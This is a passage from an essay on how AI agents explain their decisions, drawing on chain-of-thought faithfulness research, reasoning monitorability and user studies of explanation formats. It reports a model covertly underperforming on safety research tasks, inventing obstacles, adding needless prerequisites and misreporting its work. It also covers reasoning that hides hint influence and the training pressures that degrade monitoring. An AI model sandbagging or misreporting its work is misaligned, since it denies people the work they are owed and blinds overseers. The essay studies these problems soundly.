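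If 2 out of 10 attempts mention the hint, for example, the chance of finding a mention is 20% when one of the ten is picked at random and 67% when four are. In the experiment, one model reached nearly 90% with 16 attempts when the hint was a professor's opinion, while the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the chance for any of the three.

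This is weak comfort for the teacher, who would see one explanation and not sixteen.

#### Influence through the reasoning

A hint can change an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To separate the two routes, Zaman and Srivastava mixed inputs and reasoning from different runs. Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning the model wrote for each (so $c$ is no longer a count), and $p_h$ the probability it gives to the hinted answer. Then

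$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

Some invented figures show how this works:

| What the model receives | Probability of the hinted answer |
| --- | --- |
| Question without the hint, original reasoning | 10% |
| Question with the hint, original reasoning | 40% |
| Question without the hint, reasoning written under the hint | 35% |

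The direct effect here is 30 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25. In the real experiment, the indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly different from zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The results for two larger models were more mixed, and the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect on one of them.

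So the written reasoning often affects the answer, but an indirect effect does not establish that the stated reason is the real one. A hint towards fish could lead a model to write an argument for fish, which could then make the model more likely to choose fish. The reasoning would have helped to cause the answer, but a reader would still believe that the argument came from medical facts rather than the hint.

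Omissions and inventions therefore need separate treatment. An explanation that leaves out the order of the price lists is incomplete, and another sentence would fix it, but no added sentence would fix an unsound explanation that wrongly attributes the decision to knowledge about school groups. The reply by Zaman and Srivastava is a good answer to anyone who treats all omissions as deception, but it doesn't excuse the invented justifications in the second Anthropic experiment.

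The evidence is limited because most of it comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial agents. The model used to detect mentions of the hint was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But the findings held in two tests that were repeated using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint.

### Newer models

Newer models still change their answers to match hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Outside researchers can usually read only a summary of these models' reasoning, so when the summary doesn't mention a hint, they can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. The companies that develop the models can read the full reasoning, so their own tests are more informative.

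OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra after noticing odd behaviour in AI safety tasks. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI wrote matched coding tasks whose instructions presented the work as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse.

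The framing changed the result, but the reasoning mostly didn't account for it. It is much less clear why the framing had this effect. An OpenAI researcher says there is no evidence that Astra was acting strategically, and thinks it may have found the tasks suspicious without wanting to refuse them outright. An event trace couldn't settle that question, but it could expose some false explanations. If an agent reports that a file was missing and the trace shows it opened normally, a developer can reject the report without knowing the agent's motives.

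Written reasoning may also be covering less of an agent's work than it used to. According to Инк, the Russian edition of Inc., OpenAI compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones can increasingly solve difficult tasks without writing out the intermediate steps. The causes include greater ability, training methods, design choices and the wish to save on computing. If an agent works out the ticket total without writing anything down, there is less written reasoning to base an explanation on.

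It is also unclear how well test results carry over to ordinary use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real-use sessions that OpenAI analysed. A model that writes about being tested may explain itself differently from one that doesn't.

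### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and changes in ways that make high scores more likely. If the score falls whenever the written reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as passing a software test without fixing the fault, the model can score better by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. A developer who counts only the mentions would see an improvement either way, but if the model is just mentioning fewer shortcuts, its reasoning has become a worse guide to what it is doing.

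According to Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring. Google also urges the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent.

Some developers have accidentally graded the reasoning. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had done so during reinforcement learning. After investigating, it concluded that this was unlikely to have made the reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. An outside assessment, Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, found that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally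 trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

So grading the reasoning doesn't always do measurable damage. The amount of damage presumably depends on how often the reasoning is graded and what the score rewards. Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully solve the problem, because rewarding only results can still favour motivated reasoning, as Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*.

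Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe another approach, training a model to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has affected its answer. After further training that rewarded shortcuts, models trained this way almost always mentioned the shortcuts they took. Zaman and Srivastava object that the test cues closely resembled those used in training. A model that has learned to mention when a professor's opinion affected its answer might still not mention when the order of two price lists did.

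### Keeping the record apart from the display

An explanation for users has to be short, polite and easy to read, and a company will adjust its model until users like the result. If the same text is also the company's evidence of how the agent reached its decision, every adjustment alters that evidence. The company can avoid this problem by keeping the event trace and the written reasoning unedited, leaving both out of any scoring for style, and producing the short explanation as a separate text that it can revise freely.

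There is some evidence that models have less control over their written reasoning than over the text users see. In a study covered in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, more than 13 models received instructions about their reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". They complied 0.1% to 36.1% of the time, most of them less than 10%. When the instructions concerned the final answer, they complied 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. OpenAI, which took part in the study, considers current reasoning generally easy to interpret but warns that this may not last.

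OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's unedited reasoning can be far more effective for finding misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and answers.

When users see only a polished explanation, it can come to differ from the full record without their noticing. Companies also have other reasons to hide the reasoning, which can make the difference harder for outsiders to notice. Someone with access to the record therefore has to check the explanation against it, for example with a structured report like the one Vineis and colleagues developed.

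#### Neither text is the whole computation

Even unedited, a model's written reasoning is not a transcript of what happened inside the model. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several relevant experiments. In one, researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal task did not fall. In another, strings of dots worked about as well as readable reasoning. A 2025 study of open models found that between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The researchers who spoke to the magazine acknowledged that these results may not hold for the latest commercial models. Where they do hold, a reader can't tell from the text which steps mattered.

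These experiments don't contradict the mediation results, in which the reasoning did affect the answer. The effect seems to vary with the model, the task and the step. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. The paper still recommends using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, provided that anyone who presents it as an explanation also reports how faithful it is.

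Reading the reasoning can even make an auditor's judgment worse. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. A plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable. If so, an auditor would do better to judge the actions first and read the reasoning afterwards.

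The event trace is incomplete in a different way, because it records the model's inputs and outputs but not how the model got from one to the other. In the aquarium run, the model chose between the two price lists within a single call, so the trace doesn't show how it chose.

### What a short explanation can safely claim

A user can rely most on claims about things that other people can check, such as the inputs the agent received, the actions it took and the tests it ran. Claims about why the model preferred one option are much weaker. For the aquarium agent, they might compare like this:

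| Claim | How to check it | Safe to make? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "You asked about 50 children and 6 adults" | Read the request | Yes |
| "I opened the aquarium's admissions page" | Find the page in the trace | Yes |
| "I checked the total a second time" | Look for a second calculation | Only if the trace contains one |
| "I used the resident prices" | Read the calculator's input | Yes |
| "At non-resident prices, the total would be $1,298" | Repeat the calculation | Yes |
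| "If the lists had been in the other order, I would have used the other prices" | Swap the lists and run the agent many times | Only after the test |
| "I used the resident prices because school groups are usually local" | No event in the trace can confirm it | No |

The sixth claim is about a cause, but a developer can test it. The test shows how the agent tends to behave across many runs, though it can't prove what happened in the teacher's run. In the invented test, the agent used the resident prices in 6 of 20 runs even when they came second, so the order doesn't always determine which prices it uses.

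If the written reasoning contains the remark about school groups, a developer's report can include it: "Before the calculation, the model wrote that school groups usually come from nearby." The record supports that sentence, which describes the remark without implying that it caused the choice. Most users would probably miss this distinction and take any reason they read to be the real one.

The teacher doesn't need to know the agent's motive. The explanation "I used the resident prices, and I had no information about where the group lives" describes an action and a missing input, and the finance office could verify both from the trace four months later. The teacher can also see from it that they need to find out where the group lives.

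## What length and detail do for the reader

A sentence about residency helps the teacher only if the teacher reads it and acts on it, which depends partly on the layout and how much other text surrounds it. Researchers have tested bare answers, summaries, full traces, flowcharts and checklists on readers. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from measuring different things.

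### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | In the aquarium case, the teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | The reader can describe correctly how the agent reached its answer | Knows that the agent multiplied the resident prices by the number of people |
| Finding errors | The reader notices that something is wrong, and where | Sees that the page has a second price list |
| Right reliance | The reader accepts good answers and rejects or corrects bad ones | Gets a new total before buying |
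| Trust | The reader believes the agent is competent | Would use the agent for the next trip |
| Time and effort | What the reader spends on checking | Needs one minute instead of ten |

One outcome can improve without the others. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that browses the web. One participant noticed that the agent had strayed from the official website and remarked that this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. A teacher who rejected every answer would never be misled by the agent but would also get no use out of it.

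Many studies report trust, perhaps because it is easy to measure with a questionnaire, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy.

### Answers with and without the reasoning

The largest of these experiments, *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw a summary of its reasoning and the answer. The third group saw the full written reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose problems on which the chatbot would get five out of ten right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored five.

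| | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The summary made people trust the AI more but did not help them solve more problems. People who saw the full reasoning solved significantly fewer problems than either of the other groups, yet thought they had done just as well. They also did not report a higher workload, so they had no sign from their own experience that the long text was not helping.

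Every group overestimated its score by well over one problem, even though the researchers had promised a bonus for an accurate estimate. On a 100-point scale, people in all three groups were only about five to seven points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The participants' descriptions suggest what went wrong. About 35% of those with the full reasoning treated the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of those with a summary. Only 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. Another 10% of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and one of them asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

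Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who enjoyed the interaction more tended to overestimate themselves more. Once the researchers accounted for enjoyment, trust no longer predicted the overestimate. They suspect that readers mistake fluent text for their own understanding of the problem. That is plausible, but they measured enjoyment only after people had finished the problems, so people may have enjoyed the interaction more because they thought they had done well.

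#### Two models in one experiment

The result for the full reasoning needs some caution because it came from a different model. GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used it for the first two groups and gave the third group gpt-oss-20b, an open model that shows its full reasoning. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but they may have differed in style and in the kinds of mistakes they made. The button was another difference. Some of the drop from about 6.1 to 5.5 may therefore have causes other than length.

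The comparison between the answer alone and the summary doesn't have this problem, because GPT-5 produced both. The finding that a summary can raise trust without improving decisions is therefore more reliable.

#### Ratings of raw and summarised reasoning

People say they prefer shorter text. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, recruited 100 people in four groups of 25 and showed each group one kind of reasoning for the same five questions. One group saw the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Another saw a summary of that reasoning, and a third saw an explanation written afterwards, both by GPT-4o-mini. The fourth group saw short traces that a simple program built from the relevant facts.

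| Rating (1 to 5) | Raw reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Short factual trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Helped me understand why" | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

An earlier paper on the same study, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), includes the prompt for the summaries, which specified fewer than 100 words.

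Raw reasoning was far more demanding in Bhambri and colleagues' study, but workload did not differ for the law school problems. One likely reason is that Bhambri and colleagues asked people to rate the reasoning itself, so they had to read it, while people solving logic problems could skim it and take the answer.

These ratings measure how clear the text seemed. Nobody had to find a mistake, so the study can't show whether the summaries help people catch mistakes. The researchers also trained smaller models on each kind of text, and three of the four did best with the raw reasoning. Text can evidently be useful for training a model even when it is hard for people to read.

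### The layout people like and the layout that works

Explanations differ in format as well as length. The same reasoning can appear as plain steps, as a plan followed by its execution, or as a series of smaller questions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They showed the solutions to 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. In one task, they planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants which step contained it.

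| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| One of several attempts, with a score for how far they agreed | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

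The sixth format was an answer without the reasoning, where it makes little sense to ask which step is wrong.

Slightly more people preferred the plan to the plain steps, but people located far fewer errors with the plan. The series of subproblems got the most votes for critical evaluation (16 of 50), but it also produced the most false alarms. A designer who only asked users which layout helps them check an answer could easily pick the wrong one.

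The false alarms are weak evidence by themselves. Each person judged each format only once in this task, and the percentages work out to five false alarms for the subproblems and at most two for the plain steps. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% versus 57.1%, is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions for only two formats, the subproblems and the template, so those two were tested on a different mix of problems from the rest.

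Participants also had trouble telling which steps mattered. When they had to pick the step that led most directly to the answer, their agreement ranged from 0.11 for the template to 0.37 for the best format, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

The aquarium run shows how a plan could mislead. "First find the ticket prices, then calculate the total" is a sensible plan, and the agent carried it out. The mistake is in a detail the plan doesn't mention, and a reader who has just approved the plan may not look further.

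#### Three times as long

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) tried to make reasoning easier to check by splitting it into self-contained steps. Each step included its goal, premises and result, and readers could click to see which earlier steps it depended on. Repeating the context in every step made the text about three times as long as ordinary reasoning (roughly 1,090 tokens instead of 345).

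Eighty people then checked four maths solutions, two of which were wrong. Those given the longer, structured version found it significantly more useful (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, against 68% for those given the ordinary text. That difference is not statistically significant, and random guessing would average 50%.

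Only 13 of the 37 people with the longer, structured version recognised at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the extra text helped. Schröppel thinks the length may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure.

### Checking an agent's work

Logic and maths problems contain everything a reader needs to check them, but an agent's answer also depends on web pages, tools and choices that the reader never saw. Grunde-McLaughlin, who also led the work on Agentic Path Maps, and colleagues ran three studies of how people check such answers. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that can browse the web and run code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with agents, so ordinary users might well do worse.

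#### Errors that people missed in the full trace

In the first study, participants saw the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. They ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

One of nine attempts at the pizza task ended with a wrong result, as did five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items to the cart, according to the trace. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

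In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the price for a young person and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

Residents must tick a box on the aquarium's website to get the resident price. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the same agent consistently assumed that the user was a resident. The page layout therefore seems to have influenced the assumption more than any belief about the family. The user could not have learned this from a trace or from a simple reason such as "most visitors come from out of state".

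Participants called the trace verbose and repetitive and found it hard to pick up again after looking away. Still, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors they would have caught with a shorter text.

#### A flowchart, citations, or requirements and assumptions

The second study compared three ways of condensing a trace. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation version was a short written answer in which readers could click on underlined words to see the screenshot behind them. The third version set aside the order of events and listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. For the teacher's request, it might look like this:

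```
Requirements
  [x] Price of a ticket for a child aged 7 to 9
  [x] Price of an adult ticket
  [x] Total for 50 children and 6 adults
Assumptions
  -   Everyone in the group lives in the state
  -   No group discount applies
```

Software can draw up the list of requirements before the run, but not the full list of assumptions, because many of those arise only during the run.

Participants returned to a finished task and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. They could open the full trace whenever they wanted.

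| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right judgments when the answer was wrong | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right judgments when the answer was correct | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

With the flowchart, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers or gave some other mistaken verdict. Many explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they would have followed a similar process. A flowchart encourages this kind of judgment because it shows that the agent took sensible steps in a sensible order, while the error may be in how it carried out one of them.

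The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but it took over two minutes longer. Some participants found it confusing to see the facts without the story of the run. They went back to the full trace more often with this version than with the others.

The sample is too small to settle the ranking. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23, so three judgments separate each design from the next. Each design also had its own three tasks, two with a wrong answer and one with a correct answer, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

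When participants ranked the displays, the full trace came last for general preference but first for how well it would help them check an answer, though only eight of the twelve gave the second ranking. Their view is understandable because the full trace contains the most evidence, but it is hard to reconcile with the errors people had missed in it.

#### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

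For the third study, the researchers combined the best parts of these designs. The new display listed requirements and assumptions beside the full trace, and each item linked to the text and screenshots that supported it. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Each participant checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

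The researchers report the results as Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1 + n_2 - 2) - 1}\right) \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

$M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two averages, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of results in each, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the two groups combined. The term in brackets corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

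For example, when people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary trace. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67. The correction reduces this to −0.65, a medium-sized time saving. For comparisons across all the answers, the researchers used a paired version of the formula because the same people used both displays.

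| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' $g$ | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Accuracy rose from 72.9% with the ordinary trace to 77.1% with the new display. But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one did not help them catch more errors overall. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

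It made people more confident when they were wrong. Of the four effects, only this one has an interval that excludes zero, and only barely. The time saving may be real, but a study of 12 people is too small to establish it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to this result. They prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so it showed a tick whenever the trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. In the teacher's example, all three ticks would be correct, but the total would still be wrong for the class. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

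The test may have understated the benefit of the new display, because participants could use a browser and many redid the task themselves, which would help them equally with either display. Few people would do this in everyday use. But software that generated the lists automatically would make its own mistakes, and any assumption it missed would be left off the list.

### When more detail does help

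An older music study by Kulesza and colleagues seems to show the opposite. It gave 17 people explanations that varied in soundness and completeness, and three of the four best scores for understanding came from people who received the most sound and complete ones. The researchers had expected so much information to overwhelm people and a medium level of soundness and completeness to work best, but most of the people in the medium group had some of the lowest scores.

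Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Explanations that were highly sound but left a lot out led to some of the worst scores, because people concentrated on one complicated page and neglected the others. People who received complete but simplified explanations understood the system fairly well but trusted the explanations least, sometimes because the simplification was obviously wrong. One person couldn't understand why the recommender kept citing only loudness.

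With about four people per version, these are suggestive patterns rather than firm results. But they don't contradict the later experiments, for several reasons.

The researchers measured understanding by counting the correct and incorrect things participants said about how the recommender worked. They did not plant any errors for people to find. A reader can understand that the aquarium agent read a page and multiplied two prices, and still not realise that it chose the wrong ones.

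The participants also had time and a reason to read. Sessions lasted up to two hours, and after every song a researcher asked them why the system had recommended it. People who want to finish ten logic problems have much less incentive to study the reasoning when they can already see the answer.

The music explanations also gave a different kind of detail from a trace. They described how the recommender chose songs in general, so what people learned from one song helped them with the next. A trace describes a single run, and much of what a reader learns from it, such as when each page loaded, doesn't help them judge the next answer.

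#### The cost of checking

According to Lim and colleagues, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Lim and colleagues pair this argument with a finding by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues that people verify only when the effort is low enough. On this view, an explanation's length matters less than whether it makes a possible mistake easier to find.

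The teacher's explanation shows how much this cost can vary from one sentence to the next:

| Sentence | What the teacher has to do to check it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I assumed that everyone lives in the state" | Think of the class | A few seconds |
| "50 × $15 + 6 × $25 = $900" | Redo the sum | Under a minute |
| "The prices come from the aquarium's admissions page" | Open the page and read it | A minute or two |
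| "I searched thoroughly for discounts" | Repeat the search | Many minutes |

The first sentence is the easiest to check, and it contains the mistake. Adding it makes the explanation longer but much easier to check. Adding the agent's ten model calls and tool calls also makes the explanation longer, but it makes the first sentence harder to find.

This argument fits the good results for plain step-by-step reasoning, where a reader can check each step against the one before. It also fits the structured maths solutions, which made single steps easier to check but tripled the amount to read. It fits the third Magentic-UI study less well. The links in that study made evidence easier to find, and people seemed to work faster, but they caught no more errors.

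One explanation is that easy checking helps only with what the display contains. A link to a screenshot, for example, can't show a page the agent never opened. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked to see what the agent had not done, such as sources it had ignored and facts it had looked for but not found. One said that they could check particular facts but not whether the search had been complete.

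The reader's own thinking also matters. In the logic experiment, the people who seemed to use the reasoning best had formed an answer first. Fernandes and colleagues therefore suggest asking users what they think while the model is still working. This needs testing, since their own similar attempt didn't obviously work. They put the answer behind a button so that people would reason for themselves first, and participants hardly mentioned the button.

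### Summary first, details on request

Many products try to satisfy both kinds of reader by showing a short explanation and keeping the details behind a link or a menu. ChatGPT, for example, normally hides its reasoning in a section that users can expand. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so their results don't show how it compares with a summary alone.

There is reasonable evidence that people want layered explanations. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study asked for an overview that led to the details. Kulesza and colleagues suggested the same structure after noticing that people paid most attention to concrete explanations of a particular song. Few looked at the general description of how the system worked, but half of those who referred to it described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other explanation. A layered display would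 let people start with the explanation of the song and open the general description if they wanted to.

Little evidence shows that layered displays improve decisions. The third Magentic-UI study comes closest to testing this, and its layered display may have saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers.

#### How often people open the details

In the second Magentic-UI study, the full trace was available in a panel beside the condensed version. Only half of the participants used it, a total of 14 times across about 105 reviews. In the third study, where the display linked each item directly to the trace, every participant used the trace at least once. Better links probably helped, but the comparison is rough because half of the tasks in that study offered little besides the ordinary trace.

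Other kinds of detail get similar treatment: people left most of Sidecar's cards unopened and clicked few of ChatGPT's references.

All these people knew they were in a study, and most had been told to check something, so everyday users probably open less of the detail. One participant in the third Magentic-UI study admitted they can "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems.

A designer should therefore assume that most users will not see anything behind a link. The order of the agent's searches can go there, but a fact that would change the user's decision should not.

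#### When to put a detail up front

The calculation that ranked the agent's assumptions, in which the chance $p$ that the user would choose otherwise is multiplied by the size of the change $L$, needs only one addition here. If $o$ is the share of users who would open a hidden detail and $c$ is the cost of making everybody read it, the detail belongs in the short explanation when

$$(1 - o) \times p \times L > c$$

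Suppose a quarter of users would open the details, and an extra sentence costs the equivalent of $1 in time and in attention drawn from other sentences. For the residency assumption, the left side is 0.75 × $79.60, or $59.70, which is more than $1, so the assumption belongs up front. For the online booking fee, it is 0.75 × $1.20, or $0.90, which is less than $1, so the fee can stay behind the link.

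High stakes raise $L$, so more details belong in the short explanation. They may also make people more willing to open the details, but a company would be unwise to count on that. We can learn little about the effect of stakes from the experiments, because they used logic puzzles, maths problems, pizza and museum tickets, and none varied the stakes. Schröppel similarly points out that trust is hard to study when participants have nothing to lose.

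When the stakes are high, the explanation should start with a short list of things that could make the answer wrong: requirements the agent couldn't confirm and assumptions with a large effect. One participant in the second Magentic-UI study asked for much the same, with unverified requirements highlighted and assumptions in order of importance. The full trace shouldn't go at the top even in these cases, because people missed errors in it when it was in front of them, and a frightened or hurried reader is unlikely to do better.

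The natural place for such a list is just before an irreversible action. Magentic-UI already stops there to ask for approval, but a teacher who sees "Approve payment of $900?" may confirm it just because the number looks right. A better prompt would be "Does everyone in the group live in the state? If not, the price is higher." The teacher has to think about the class to answer, and if the answer is no, the agent can correct the total before it pays.

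## What safety policies keep out of explanations

The aquarium agent can tell the teacher everything that matters, because nobody can do much harm with a ticket price. Explaining a decision is harder for a bank's agent that holds a suspicious payment, because the customer needs to know why the money hasn't moved, but a criminal could use the same information to get the next payment through.

Companies that train models publish rules for such cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and covers secrecy in some detail. OpenAI issued a new version on 29 October 2026, which its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a way to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the absolute prohibitions and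 the order of priority among instructions had hardly changed. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. These documents describe intended behaviour, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the new version.

Between them, these rules and the companies' other policies keep five kinds of detail out of explanations:

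| Detail | How revealing it can cause harm | What the agent can usually still explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous technical content | The reason for a refusal confirms or completes a recipe | The general danger and a safe alternative |
| Personal data | The reader learns something private about another person | The practical effect, in general terms |
| Confidential instructions | A competitor copies them, or a user finds a way around them | What the agent can't do, and who can |
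| Detection rules | A criminal stays just under the limit | The kind of warning sign, and what to do next |
| Raw reasoning | Another company trains a model on it | Actions, sources and assumptions |

### Dangerous technical content

Suppose someone lists three chemicals and a mixing order and asks whether the procedure has any use. If the AI agent replies that it can't help because the product is a nerve agent, it has still answered the question by telling the person what the procedure makes.

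The 2025 Model Spec contains a very similar case. OpenAI wants the model to reply that it isn't aware of any such use and that the steps sound like industrial chemistry, because a refusal would confirm the guess.

A yes-or-no confirmation reveals at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of possibilities. Twenty confirmations can therefore single out one recipe among about a million ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576). A filter that checks each explanation separately might pass all twenty. Quoting the rule behind a refusal can also reveal dangerous information, because a detailed policy against revealing it may contain some of it.

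Written reasoning can include dangerous material even when the answer is harmless. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes how Anthropic handled this when it first showed users the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In rare cases, the reasoning might touch on child safety, cyber attacks or dangerous weapons in a harmful way. Anthropic encrypted that part of the text but let the model continue, since such thoughts might still contribute to a good answer. Users saw a notice that the rest of the thought process was not available.

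There is little evidence on how often an explanation, rather than an answer, helps someone build a weapon. In controlled studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some participants got further on weapons-related tasks than they would have with online information alone, but every attempt contained critical failures. Those studies measured help with the task itself, and the model is now old. The case for screening explanations rests mainly on the argument that a confirmation can be as useful as an instruction.

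The same argument doesn't justify vague answers about ordinary dangers. A person who asks about mixing bleach and ammonia should hear that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. OpenAI has committed to giving people easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products. In most cases an agent can give the warning and leave out the quantities and conditions that would make it useful as a recipe.

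### Personal data

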